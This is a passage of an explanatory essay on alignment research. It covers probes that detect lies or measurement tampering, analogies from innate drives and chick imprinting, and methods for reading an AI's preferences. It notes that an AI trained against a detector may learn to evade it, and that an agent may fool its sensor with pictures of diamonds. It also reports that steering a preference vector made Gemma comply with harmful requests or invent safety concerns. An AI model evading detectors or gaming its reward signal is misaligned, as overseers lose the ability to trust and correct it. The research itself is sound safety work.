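The game is easy in one respect because the prompt states the bit, so the probe may just be reading a stored copy. When the model had to infer the bit, none of the versions Jayabahu tested lied reliably. The successful probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from adding rivals.

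Measurement tampering is a closer match to the SmartVault. In these tests, several measurements indicate that something has happened, and a detector must decide whether it really has. To test proposed solutions, Friedl and colleagues recommend benchmarks like the one Roger and colleagues published in 2023.

In the experiments on obedience, sycophancy and rivals, probes improved once their training data included cases in which the truth differed from its imitation. Designers can write some of these cases before the AI exists. For instance, orders to answer wrongly work with any model that understands instructions and knows the facts. Sycophantic lies can't be written in advance, because researchers have to see how the finished model changes its own answers. In either case, someone has to know the truth to label the example. The researchers did, because they had chosen questions about cities,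 arithmetic and secret bits. Nobody could label a theft that depends on unknown physics. Training an AI against a detector can also degrade the detector, because the AI may learn to evade it instead of becoming honest.

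## How do genes attach drives to concepts a brain has not yet learned?

Labeled examples require someone who knows the right answers, but animals' brains seem to learn what to care about without one. An animal's genes are set at conception, before its brain has learned anything. Most people grow up to care about their relatives, their standing with others and their own safety, and these concerns are too widespread to be accidents of upbringing. Genes must therefore somehow influence what a brain will want, even though they are set before it learns the concepts involved. Designers are in a similar position when they need a detector to define an AI's goal before training.

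### Why genes can't point to a concept

Suppose genes built a circuit that made a person afraid whenever they thought about death. The circuit would need a connection to the neurons that represent death. But people have to learn what death is, and the concept probably forms in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. If the connections there are largely random at first, the concept will end up in different neurons in different people. Even the broad area that processes language varies in position from one person to another. Genes therefore can't specify the concept's location in advance, a problem alignment researchers call information inaccessibility.

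Sensory signals arrive in predictable places. For example, the nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye are in much the same place in everyone, so genes could wire a detector for cute faces to them and connect its output to a feeling of pleasure. Genes could not do the same for thoughts about one's family, a rival's status or money already spent on a failing project, because these thoughts have no predictable location in the brain. If this argument is right, genes may have found another way to attach drives to such concepts, which AI designers may or may not be able to copy. Alternatively, people's values may come from simple innate circuits and learning, without any innate detector for the concepts themselves.

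One possible answer is that concepts form in roughly predictable places. The visual cortex learns edges first, then shapes, then whole objects, and each stage might settle in a standard position relative to the one before. People blind from birth seem to be a counterexample. Their visual areas take on other functions, so a circuit wired to the region next to those areas would miss the concept of a person. Yet blind people care about others as much as anyone.

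Newer evidence weakens this counterexample. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, trained adults blind from birth to recognize faces converted into sound. The fusiform gyrus, a region that responds to faces in sighted people, then responded more to the trained faces than to other things converted the same way. *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* reports a similar result and notes that the position of this area varies little between adults. But even if the region is known, a detector still has to identify which of the many patterns of activity there represents a face.

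Another reply is that genes could pick out a concept with a few constraints. They might store some compressed patterns typical of trees and, once the brain has matured, strengthen the connection to whichever neuron responds to them most. The constraints can single out the right neuron without defining a tree exactly. For death, the constraints might describe something that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and stops other creatures from acting. Skeptics answer that illness and sleep are also learned concepts, so the genes would first need a way to locate those. They add that fear of death needs no special circuit, because people who want almost anything else have a reason to stay alive. The proposal also relies on generalization from easy cases, which is often unreliable in probes.

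A third reply starts from the fact that the systems regulating hunger, temperature and responses to danger evolved long before the cortex. If the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from these older systems, its concept of an armed stranger will be tied to the body's fear response from the beginning, and genes would not need to encode a way to find the concept later.

### A crude detector trains a better one

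Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, proposes a detailed answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). Byrnes divides the brain into a "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, and a "Steering Subsystem", which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The Learning Subsystem starts with random connections and learns during life. Genes specify the Steering Subsystem in detail, and it produces innate drives and reactions. The cortex contains an enormous number of unlabeled patterns, and some of them, such as the one that represents being insulted, have to trigger the right reaction. Byrnes calls the difficulty of linking these patterns to the right reactions the "symbol grounding problem".

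Fear of spiders is the easiest example. Byrnes thinks the brainstem contains a simple visual detector that responds to skittering movement and makes a person tense. The detector also fires at centipedes and misses an odd-looking spider that sits still.

A second circuit, which Byrnes calls a "short-term predictor", receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict the brainstem's reaction. Byrnes places most of these predictors in the amygdala and neighboring regions. They do the same job as a probe. In the simplest version, the predicted reaction s is a weighted sum of the cortical signals aᵢ, as in a linear probe. After each experience, every weight wᵢ changes according to the error:

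new wᵢ = old wᵢ + η(y − s)aᵢ

The label y is 1 if the brainstem's detector fired and 0 if not, and η is the learning rate. Suppose one cortical signal equals 1 whenever the person sees or thinks about a spider, its weight starts at 0, and η is 0.5. If no other signals matter, the first three sightings raise the weight to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875.

The predictor's output can also trigger the reaction by itself. When someone says there is a spider behind you, the cortical signal becomes active and the predictor outputs 0.875, so you feel tense even though the brainstem's detector has detected nothing. The reaction now depends on the learned concept as well as the movement.

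This only works if the predictor learns at the right times. If the person only imagined a spider, y would be 0, and a single update would cut the weight from 0.875 to about 0.44. A person who was daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appeared might also learn to fear Taylor Swift. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem prevents both errors by pulling attention to the spider before the predictor learns, and by keeping the learning rate close to zero unless the person is attending to what they see.

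Under this scheme, the concept of a spider can be anywhere in the cortex, because the innate circuits receive only the predictor's output, through a connection that genes can specify. Similarly, designers can decide where a probe's output will go before they can know its weights. The genes supply a training procedure, and the labels come from a crude sensor instead of a person.

### Reactions to other people's feelings

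Many social drives depend on facts that no simple sensor can detect, such as whether a colleague called Zoe is pleased with you. Byrnes proposes that the brain trains a predictor on your own feelings and then uses it on someone else's. While you attend to your own body, the predictor learns which cortical patterns go with feeling pleased. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking signal that another person is present, which briefly turns your attention away from your own body. For a fraction of a second, the patterns in your cortex that represent feelings reflect how Zoe seems to feel, and the predictor responds to them as it would to your own.

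Innate circuits can then make it rewarding when a friend seems pleased and unpleasant when an enemy does. Byrnes thinks the same circuit explains why people want to be liked. It responds strongly to eye contact, and people who look you in the eye are usually thinking about you, so the pleasure it detects is often pleasure at something you did.

If this is correct, innate social drives can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel. A signal that Zoe is looking at a saxophone would be useless to the brainstem, which has no concept of a saxophone. Byrnes is very confident about the crude detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about reading other people's feelings, and much less confident about the specific social drives. Rats will free trapped companions, but only ones they are friendly with. This fits the theory, but Byrnes acknowledges that simpler explanations would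 also account for it, such as an innate reward for hearing a happy squeak.

### The test case of newly hatched chicks

Filial imprinting is a better test because biologists can control everything a newly hatched bird sees. Chicks, ducklings and goslings learn to recognize a conspicuous object soon after hatching and then follow it. The object is usually their mother, but goslings have also imprinted on boots and boxes.

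In an earlier essay, *Symbol Grounding & Human Social Instincts*, Byrnes sketched how this might work. In his sketch, the optic tectum, a simple image processor in the gosling's midbrain, detects something roughly like a mother. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, this detection trains a predictor to respond to whatever the gosling is seeing. The learning rate then drops permanently to zero, and the gosling gets an innate reward for being near anything the predictor recognizes. Byrnes had not read the research on imprinting in depth, so that research is a fairly independent check on the sketch.

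Chicks have crude innate detectors. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, hatched 765 chicks in complete darkness. They put each chick in an 80-centimeter runway for six minutes, with a different animation of 13 moving points of light at each end. The chicks spent more time near points that moved like the joints of a walking hen than near points that rotated as a rigid object or moved at random. But they showed no preference for the hen over a walking cat, or over a scrambled hen in which each point kept its original movement but started from the wrong place.

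Chicks also have a similarly broad innate preference for heads and faces. According to *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026), it leads them to approach a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator.

The preferences chicks learn are much more specific. To measure them, researchers let a chick choose between a familiar object and a new one, and record the percentage of its approach directed at the familiar one. A score of 50 means no preference, and 100 means the chick approached only the familiar object. Fifteen minutes with a rotating, illuminated box can create a preference that lasts at least two days. After four 50-minute sessions with a lifelike model of a jungle fowl, chicks could distinguish it from another model with similar plumage. In a separate experiment, researchers trained chicks for two hours on whichever of two artificial objects the chicks had liked less, and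 the average score for that object rose from 39.8 to 73.0.

The learned target can even be abstract. Researchers imprinted ducklings on a pair of objects with either the same shape or different shapes, then offered them two pairs of new objects. The ducklings preferred the pair with the familiar relation. An innate drive had become attached to sameness or difference, which no detector for "mother" could have specified in advance.

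### Where the chick stores its target

Chicks store much of the learned target in a small part of the forebrain, the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM). *Molecular mechanisms of memory in imprinting* puts its size at about 3 percent of the forebrain's main division. Chicks did not imprint if researchers had removed the IMM on both sides before training. In another experiment that McCabe describes, researchers stimulated the IMM for five hours with 1.5 or 4.5 electrical pulses per second. The chicks later preferred to approach a light that flashed at the same rate. Stimulating two visual areas did not have this effect.

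The innate preference depends on something other than the IMM. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) reports that damage to the IMM eliminated learned preferences for boxes and cylinders but only partly reduced preferences for a stuffed fowl. *Filial Imprinting* adds that a nerve poison that impairs imprinting leaves the innate preference intact. According to *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, no forebrain damage studied before its publication had removed the innate preference, which probably depends on the route from the eye to the optic tectum. Byrnes's division between a crude innate detector and a separate learned one therefore fits chicks well.

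The period for imprinting is longer and less strict than the sketch's three-hour window. It usually lasts several days, and imprinting helps to end it, because a chick attached to one object avoids others. But chicks that avoid a second object can still imprint on it after enough exposure. Matsushima, Izumi and Vallortigara (2024), in *The domestic chick as an animal model of autism spectrum disorder*, explain that seeing movement increases the supply of active thyroid hormone to the IMM, which reopens the period. In domestic chicks, extra hormone cannot extend it beyond about 10 days after hatching.

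The innate detector also seems to do a different job from the one in Byrnes's sketch, where it labels what the chick is seeing as "mother". In biologists' two-process theory, the detector makes the chick approach and watch certain things, and the chick then learns about whatever it watches. This theory more easily explains why a chick can imprint on a box with no face and no animal-like movement. It is also closer to Byrnes's later account, in which the brainstem controls attention. Matsushima and colleagues report that moving points of light produced stronger imprinting when they moved like an animal, and that chicks with a stronger preference for such movement imprinted more strongly.

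The biggest gap between the imprinting evidence and Byrnes's proposal concerns the predictor. Byrnes places most predictors in the amygdala and nearby regions, whereas Matsushima and colleagues compare the IMM to the mammalian neocortex. The IMM may therefore contain the learned concept while another region attaches a drive to it. *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala* suggests that regions involved in social behavior might be responsible for the bonding. The imprinting experiments are good evidence that a crude detector can steer learning toward a target, but much weaker evidence for the circuit Byrnes proposes.

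The stored target also changes after training. In one experiment, two groups of chicks spent two hours with a red box. Researchers let one group rest for the next several hours but turned the other group's running wheel for one minute every half hour to keep them from sleeping soundly. The groups then swapped treatments. The chicks that had rested first ended with an average score of 84.8, and the others with 56.2. The lower score was not evidence of imprinting. Individual neurons in the IMM gained and lost their response to the box during this time.

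If the right side of the IMM is intact after training, the memory can also spread within a day to another region, which has not yet been identified. Chicks then recognize the object even after losing the whole IMM. A probe fitted to particular neurons on the first day might fail on the second, as many of Duan's probes did after fine-tuning. The chick still follows the correct object, so its brain must be able to read the memory after it spreads. Knowing how would help designers, but the experiments McCabe reviews do not explain it.

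### Imprinting on the wrong object

A chick that follows a red box has learned correctly from misleading examples. The innate detectors can't distinguish a hen from a cat by movement, so their accuracy depends mostly on where the chick hatches. If hatchlings see their mother 99 times as often as all other moving animals combined, a detector that responds equally to all animals will be right 99 percent of the time. In a laboratory where the only moving thing is a box, the chick may learn to follow only the box.

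This resembles the problem of the two reporters. "My mother" and "the first conspicuous moving thing I saw" pick out the same object in almost every nest, so the chick's training can't separate them. The labels are crude, but they are enough when only one suitable candidate is present, and the result is usually precise because the chick's visual system supplies the details of the particular hen.

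Some imprinting mistakes correct themselves. Matsushima and colleagues note that a chick's preference for an artificial object gradually gives way to a preference for more natural ones, such as stuffed hens. When both objects are artificial, however, chicks that have switched to a second one tend to return to the first. This is probably because the innate preference keeps drawing the chick toward animals but does not favor one artificial object over another. If so, it can correct only errors that the crude detector can recognize, and would do little for a chick that had imprinted on a duck.

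*Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain* supports this view with a model in which imprinting gradually updates innate color preferences. For chicks that had spent one day with a red object, the model accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how they responded to other colors. For chicks exposed to a yellow object, it accounted for only 39 percent, partly because there was little variation to explain.

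### How far the comparison carries over

Evolution had advantages that AI designers lack. Over an enormous number of generations, innate circuits that led to more surviving offspring spread without anyone having to interpret a brain. Designers can also try a training procedure on many small models, but they may get few chances with a very capable AI, and they can't learn from a failure that kills everyone.

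Each generation also had much the same brain as the one before, with the same eyes and brainstem, and lived in similar surroundings. A detector that relied on these regularities could improve slowly. An AI, however, might have a new architecture, or learn in an environment that its own actions are changing.

Evolution could also tolerate errors. A species survives if a few chicks follow boots instead of their mother, and human societies survive even though some people care only about themselves. Such a failure rate might be unacceptable in a powerful AI, especially if every copy of it had the same flaw.

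Even so, evolved drives only approximate what evolution selected for. Natural selection favored whatever left more descendants, but people want food, sex and company, and many use contraception. They also trigger their own crude detectors on purpose, for example with artificial sweeteners. An AI trained with a crude sensor might do the same, like the agent that shows its webcam pictures of diamonds. The biological case is therefore better evidence that simple signals can produce complicated and fairly predictable wants than that designers could use them to produce exactly the wants they intended.

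The comparison also depends on how much the cortex has to learn, which scientists still dispute. *Face detection mechanisms* (2024), by Kobylkov and Vallortigara, reviews evidence on both sides. Monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face areas in the cortex, which suggests that experience creates them. But human babies one to four days old already respond distinctively to face-like patterns, and this response seems to come partly from the cortex. Kobylkov and Vallortigara also helped find that, in chicks that had never seen a face, some forebrain neurons responded strongly to a simple face pattern and much less when it was upside down or asymmetrical. They caution that the signals might originate in older parts of the brain and only pass through these regions.

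Innate detectors can also respond to more complex things than skittering movement. *Neural selectivity for social interactions in the infant brain* notes that newly hatched chicks prefer to watch two hens moving toward each other over two hens moving back-to-back. If the forebrain contains some such concepts at birth, genes could attach drives to them directly. The genes' success would then be less relevant to AI, because most neural networks begin training with random weights. People would still have to learn most of what they care about as adults, such as money or a promotion, and genes could influence those wants only indirectly.

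## How can a detector tell what an AI wants from what it knows?

Even if designers could give an AI drives the way genes give them to a chick, they would still have to check what the AI ended up wanting. Its choices depend on its preferences, its beliefs, and how well it pursues those preferences, and behavior alone does not separate the three.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function, which gives a number to every action in every situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behavior. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behavior, which many combinations of planner and reward function could produce.

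### Three explanations of one action

Suppose an AI can guard a diamond or leave it, and it guards it. At least three combinations fit:

| Planner | Reward for guarding | Reward for leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Guard |
| Takes the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Guard |
| Guards whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Guard |

A rational AI that wants to guard the diamond therefore behaves exactly like an anti-rational AI that wants to leave it unguarded, and like an AI that wants nothing and guards it by reflex.

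Most people would dismiss the anti-rational AI as a needlessly complicated idea, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it is not complicated. They measure complexity by K, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. If a pair (p, R) explains the behavior π, then running p on R produces π, so π can be only slightly more complex than the pair:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

It also takes very little code to turn π into a planner that ignores its reward and always does what π does, so the explanation without any reward is about as simple as the simplest one that fits. So is an explanation that gives the agent a reward of 1 for doing whatever it does. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost no code, so every sensible explanation has an opposite that is nearly as simple.

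More data would not help, because the argument assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Counting a program's running time as part of its complexity doesn't help either. The uncertainty can also do harm. If an assistant acting on this AI's behalf can't tell R from −R, its safest option is to toss a coin between guarding and leaving, which loses half of the greatest possible amount whichever reward is right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem that no strategy can guarantee a loss smaller than half of the worst case if the reward could be anything.

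These results assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the true explanation is usually more complex than the degenerate ones, but this part of the argument is informal and concerns people, whose biases take a lot of detail to describe. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. An AI with fewer biases might have a true explanation that is nearly as short as the degenerate ones. That would only produce a tie, and choosing between R and −R would be as hard as before.

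Designers therefore need assumptions about what agents tend to want or how they tend to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People must already share some of them, because they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

### What the inside of an agent adds

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show how an agent's internals could help distinguish what it wants from what it knows. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two missing tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards. Her call fits two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and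 have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

The two versions of Alice follow different algorithms. If she wants money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. If she wants to please Bob, she estimates that chance from his manner and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read the algorithm could work out what Alice wants, provided they also knew that the variable labeled "chance of winning" really represents her belief about that chance.

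Armstrong's later post *Learning human preferences* distinguishes levels of access to an agent. With black-box access, an observer can see how the agent responds to every input. White-box access also includes the agent's algorithm, but without labels on its parts. Structured white-box access adds the labels, so the observer knows which module contains beliefs, which contains preferences and which selects actions. Researchers who have a network's weights have white-box access, and they want a detector to supply some of the labels.

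According to Armstrong, simplicity is a good guide to an agent's algorithm but a poor guide to which parts of it are beliefs and which are preferences. In the post's diagram, observations feed into both beliefs and preferences, which both feed into the action selector, so swapping the two labels doesn't change the diagram's structure. An observer could also draw the boundary of the action selector so widely that it contains nearly the whole agent and the preference module only passes information along. This is the same explanation as guarding by reflex, and it is simpler because it doesn't have to specify where the real boundaries are.

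Richer assumptions about the labels can exclude such answers. For example, Armstrong suggests that observations should change preferences much more slowly than beliefs. Designers could check this by giving an AI new evidence and measuring how much each candidate module changes.

Two commenters on the post disagree about whether there is anything for a detector to find. One suggests that preferences may be something onlookers calculate from many parts of the algorithm, rather than a part of it. The other argues that separating preferences from everything else makes agents much easier to describe. For example, observers who know what each hockey team wants can predict how the play will change when the teams switch sides for the second period. They couldn't do this if they had only memorized the players' movements.

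The hockey example is a good argument against explanations that merely list behavior, but a team that wanted to lose and always did the opposite of what it wanted would switch sides just as smoothly. Armstrong replies that people find this way of dividing up an agent simple because they have a theory of mind, an innate or learned model of how others think. Armstrong thinks researchers should test empirically whether it is also simple for a program without one.

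Designers can also raise some internal number for an option and see whether the AI then chooses that option more often. If it does, they can treat the number as a measure of preference, whether it is positive or negative in the network. This relies on the normative assumption that the AI tends to choose what it rates higher. That seems reasonable for a capable AI, though designers who rely on it would mistake a consistent bias for a want.

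### Definitions that apply to any program

Designers could also put their normative assumptions into a mathematical definition of preference and apply it to whatever AI they end up with. They could write the definition before the AI exists, and the most ambitious versions would not require knowing the AI's framework.

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel describe agents whose hypotheses cover both physical states and the results of computations. Different hypotheses can use different kinds of physical states, so these agents, unlike AIXI-atomic, are not committed to classical atoms. An operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the universe runs under a given hypothesis. An AI or a person can then be identified as a program the universe is running, whatever the universe is made of.

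Kosoy has also proposed a score for how well a program G pursues a utility function U:

g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well by U as G's own policy)

Suppose a program chooses ten times between a diamond and an empty box and takes the diamond every time. If U counts diamonds, a random policy has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing as well, so g is 10 bits. If U counts empty boxes, every policy does at least as well as this one, so g is 0. The score rules out the anti-rational explanation because it is based on the assumption that programs do better than chance at getting what they want.

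A utility function that rewards the program for making exactly these ten choices also scores 10 bits. Kosoy's proposal therefore gives each function a weight of 2^(g − K(U)), which favors simple functions and penalizes one that just lists the choices. But if a short program generates the choices, a reward for following that program may be nearly as simple as a reward for diamonds, so part of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains.

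Kosoy thinks the strongest objection to infra-Bayesian physicalism is that its "monotonicity principle" appears to conflict with human preferences. Under this principle, running more computations can never make the world worse, which makes it hard to represent an ordinary wish that a painful experience not happen.

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, starts from ethics. Preference utilitarianism is the view that people should try to satisfy everyone's preferences, and a formal version needs a way to find those preferences in a physical world. Oesterheld uses cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. An agent a is a structure within the grid, and Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it has utility function u:

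P(u | a) ∝ P(a | u) · P(u)

Most of the difficulty is in choosing P(a | u), the probability that a system would have structure a if its utility function were u. This term has the same role as the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, so whoever chooses it also decides which of the system's behaviors count as mistakes.

A third definition is narrower. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues U than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single choice among n actions, the predicted probability of action a is proportional to e^(βU(a)), where β is how consistently the system pursues U. The score is the average of

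log₂ P(a) − log₂ (1/n)

for the best value of β. A system that takes a diamond over an empty box 90 percent of the time scores about 0.53 bits. One that always takes the diamond scores 1 bit, and one that takes it half the time scores 0. The arithmetic gives U and −U the same score if β can be negative, so the sign again depends on assuming that the system tries to get what it wants.

| | Inputs | Output | Main assumptions | Can it be computed? |
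|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy and Appel, with Kosoy's score | A hypothesis about the universe and a program running in it | A weight for every utility function | Programs beat random policies, and simpler functions are likelier | Not exactly, since no program can calculate K in general |
| Oesterheld | The history of a cellular automaton and the agent's place in it | A probability for every utility function | A prior over functions and a model of how agents with each function look | Oesterheld calls it "not immediately applicable" |
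| MacDermott and colleagues | A causal model of the environment, the system's policy and a candidate goal | A degree of goal-directedness | The system pursues its goal with random errors | Yes, with algorithms that the paper provides |

Only one definition has working algorithms, and it needs a causal model whose variables someone has already chosen. To test whether an AI pursues diamonds, designers would have to supply a variable for diamonds. Other definitions require less knowledge of the framework, but nobody can yet apply them to a neural network.

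### Reading the target of a search

John Wentworth, who helped develop the theory of natural latents, suggested a more practical approach in 2022. To get a diamond into a vault, an AI might need a truck, and to use the truck it might need fuel. An efficient AI could use one general search procedure that takes any target as input and returns a plan for reaching it, rather than learn a separate planning method for each problem. Such a procedure needs a place where the target goes, and designers who found that place could read the target or replace it.

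This would physically separate the planner from the reward. Designers could also determine the reward's sign by inserting their own targets and checking that the resulting plans achieve them. They could describe in advance what to look for.

However, it is unclear whether training produces a single procedure of this kind. An AI might instead have many specialized methods, possibly representing its targets differently in each. Even with a general search, the target would usually be a subgoal such as "buy fuel", and designers would have to trace it back to whatever set it. In a language model, that might be the user's request, in which case designers would learn what task the model was working on, but not what it would do if it had a choice. They would also have to translate the target from the AI's own concepts.

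### Fitting a utility function to a language model's choices

Other researchers begin with choices and then look for something inside the network that predicts them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question in both orders, because a model's answer can depend on which option comes first.

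They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen so that the following formula matched the answers as closely as possible:

P(the model prefers x to y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose x about 92 percent of the time. The formula is a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Using it means assuming that the model usually chooses what it values more and that its errors are random.

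This formula fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. The fitted utilities also implied preferences that a model might deny if asked. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

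Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from the models' activations. In larger models, the predicted utilities were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices. But a probe might reach this accuracy by detecting only what an outcome is about. If a model dislikes every outcome involving violence, a detector for violence will predict many of its choices without measuring how much the model likes anything.

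### The preference vector

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* by looking for an evaluative representation, an internal signal of how good an option is to the model rather than what the option is like. For example, calling ice cream good is evaluative, while calling it cold is descriptive.

They used the same general method as Mazeika and colleagues, but asked models to choose which of two tasks to carry out. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. They used 4,000 tasks to fit a linear probe, 1,000 to choose its settings and 1,000 to test it. The probe reads activations near the end of the prompt and predicts the task's utility. Gilg and colleagues call its list of coefficients the preference vector. These are the main results for the two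 models they tested, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B:

| Test | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the utilities of new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| The same, for topics absent from training | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Distance between scores of true and false statements, in standard deviations | 1.9 | 1.27 |
| Change in the probability of choosing a task when researchers add or subtract the vector | 0.94 | 0.06 |

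For comparison, the researchers trained another probe on the same utilities, using activations from a separate model that only encodes text. This probe predicted the utilities less accurately, especially for new topics. Some of what the preference vector measures is therefore probably specific to the model making the choice.

A stronger test is to change what the model prefers while keeping the task the same. Gilg and colleagues did this with personas, characters that a model plays. One prompt described an evil persona, a man who enjoys cruelty and is disgusted by constructive work. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and added a response fulfilling each request. Gemma's probe scored the harmful versions an average of 4.52 lower than the harmless ones with no persona, but 1.15 higher with the evil persona. The text-only probe still scored them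 1.01 lower with the evil persona, compared with 3.23 lower without it.

This reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only when the probe read the end of the response. The evil persona narrowed the difference but did not reverse it at the end of the user's request in Gemma, or at either position in Qwen. In another test, the text-only probe's scores for true and false statements also reversed when the prompt told the model to lie, so this probe is not a purely descriptive baseline.

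A subtler test worked in both models. The researchers gave each model two versions of a ten-sentence biography that differed in only one sentence, which said the character was either fascinated or bored by something, such as talks about AI. Out of 50 tasks, the one relevant to that sentence had the largest difference in probe score between the two versions in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. This shows that the score changes with small changes in context, though a probe that measured only how well a task suits the character's stated interests would also have passed.

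### Does the vector guide choices?

A signal can predict a model's choices even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether Gemma uses the preference vector, Gilg and colleagues added it to the model's activations for one task and subtracted it from the activations for the other. As they varied the strength, the probability that Gemma chose the first task went from about 0.01 to about 0.99. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The effect was similar when one task was harmful and the other harmless. Changing only one task's activations had about half the effect. They chose which range of strengths to show after seeing the results, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on that choice.

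Adding the vector throughout a harmful request raised Gemma's compliance from 0 to 65 percent. Subtracting it made Gemma refuse some harmless requests and invent safety concerns. But at the strongest positive setting, Gemma also turned down some work as beneath it, so the vector doesn't simply control obedience.

In Qwen, where the probe predicted utilities best, the vector had almost no effect on choices. This pilot used only ten pairs of tasks, but raising the vector's strength as much as 40-fold did not help. Qwen routes its computations through different groups of neurons for different inputs, which may make it harder to control with a single vector.

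When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector's direction from Gemma's activations, the model still made the same choice in 98 to 99 percent of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices. Similarly, in Sutter and colleagues' test of addition, a variable could change a model's answers although the model did not need it. Gilg and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the model spreads the choice over many directions. They claim that their direction predicts and influences preferences, not that it is the only one that does. An AI could therefore want something for reasons that a detector using this vector would not capture.

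### Whose preferences does the probe measure?

The probe was trained on choices the model made as its default persona, a helpful assistant. It might therefore measure that persona's preferences, those of an underlying model that plays every persona, or what the model expects its trainers to approve of.

Gilg and colleagues tested the first two possibilities with seven personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character. A probe that always reported the assistant's preferences would do badly on characters who disagree with the assistant. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's utilities, but +0.243 with the predictions of the assistant's probe. In all 42 combinations of one persona's probe with another persona's choices, the probe predicted the choices better than the first persona's utilities alone did. The personas evidently represent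 preferences in partly the same way.

They don't share all of it. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the evil character's preferences. When the researchers trained a probe on one persona and applied it to another, leaving out the assistant, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the first persona's preferences and only 0.43 with the second's. A designer who relied on such a probe might learn more about the first persona than the second. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average correlation for a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71.

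Gilg and colleagues checked whether the errors of all the probes pointed toward one common set of preferences, and found no such pattern. The errors resembled the assistant's preferences no more than they resembled those of several other personas. A common set might have appeared if a language model were, as some people imagine, a single alien agent playing every persona.

The same vector can also have different effects depending on the persona. With the evil prompt, adding it raised an AI judge's average rating of how evil Gemma's answers were from 3.14 to 4.9. Without a persona, the rating stayed at about 1. The vector seems to represent something like "this is what I would choose", where "I" is whichever character the model is playing.

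All of these personas came from prompts. Designers would be more worried about an AI whose character had changed in training, and the evidence that probes work on such an AI is mixed. A probe trained on Llama 3.1 8B predicted the preferences of eleven fine-tuned characters better than Llama's own utilities did. But when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, the assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of +0.05 with the assistant's preferences. A new probe fitted to the sadist's choices reached 0.71, so the sadist's preferences could still be read, but not with the old probe.

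These experiments don't settle whether the probe measures expected approval. The assistant's favorite tasks are often ones that its training rewarded. The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, as truth probes do, and training usually rewards true statements. Gilg and colleagues give good evidence that the vector doesn't just measure obedience to a persona prompt, since it could make the evil character choose harmless tasks. But this doesn't rule out expected approval, because a model could predict its trainers' approval without a persona prompt.

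### Changing what a model believes about its grader

During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model that wants to do what its developers intend and a model that wants a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to tell them apart by changing what the model believes (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

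The same approach would work on Alice. If someone convinced her that Bob held the two missing tens, she would fold if she wanted money and call if she wanted him to win.

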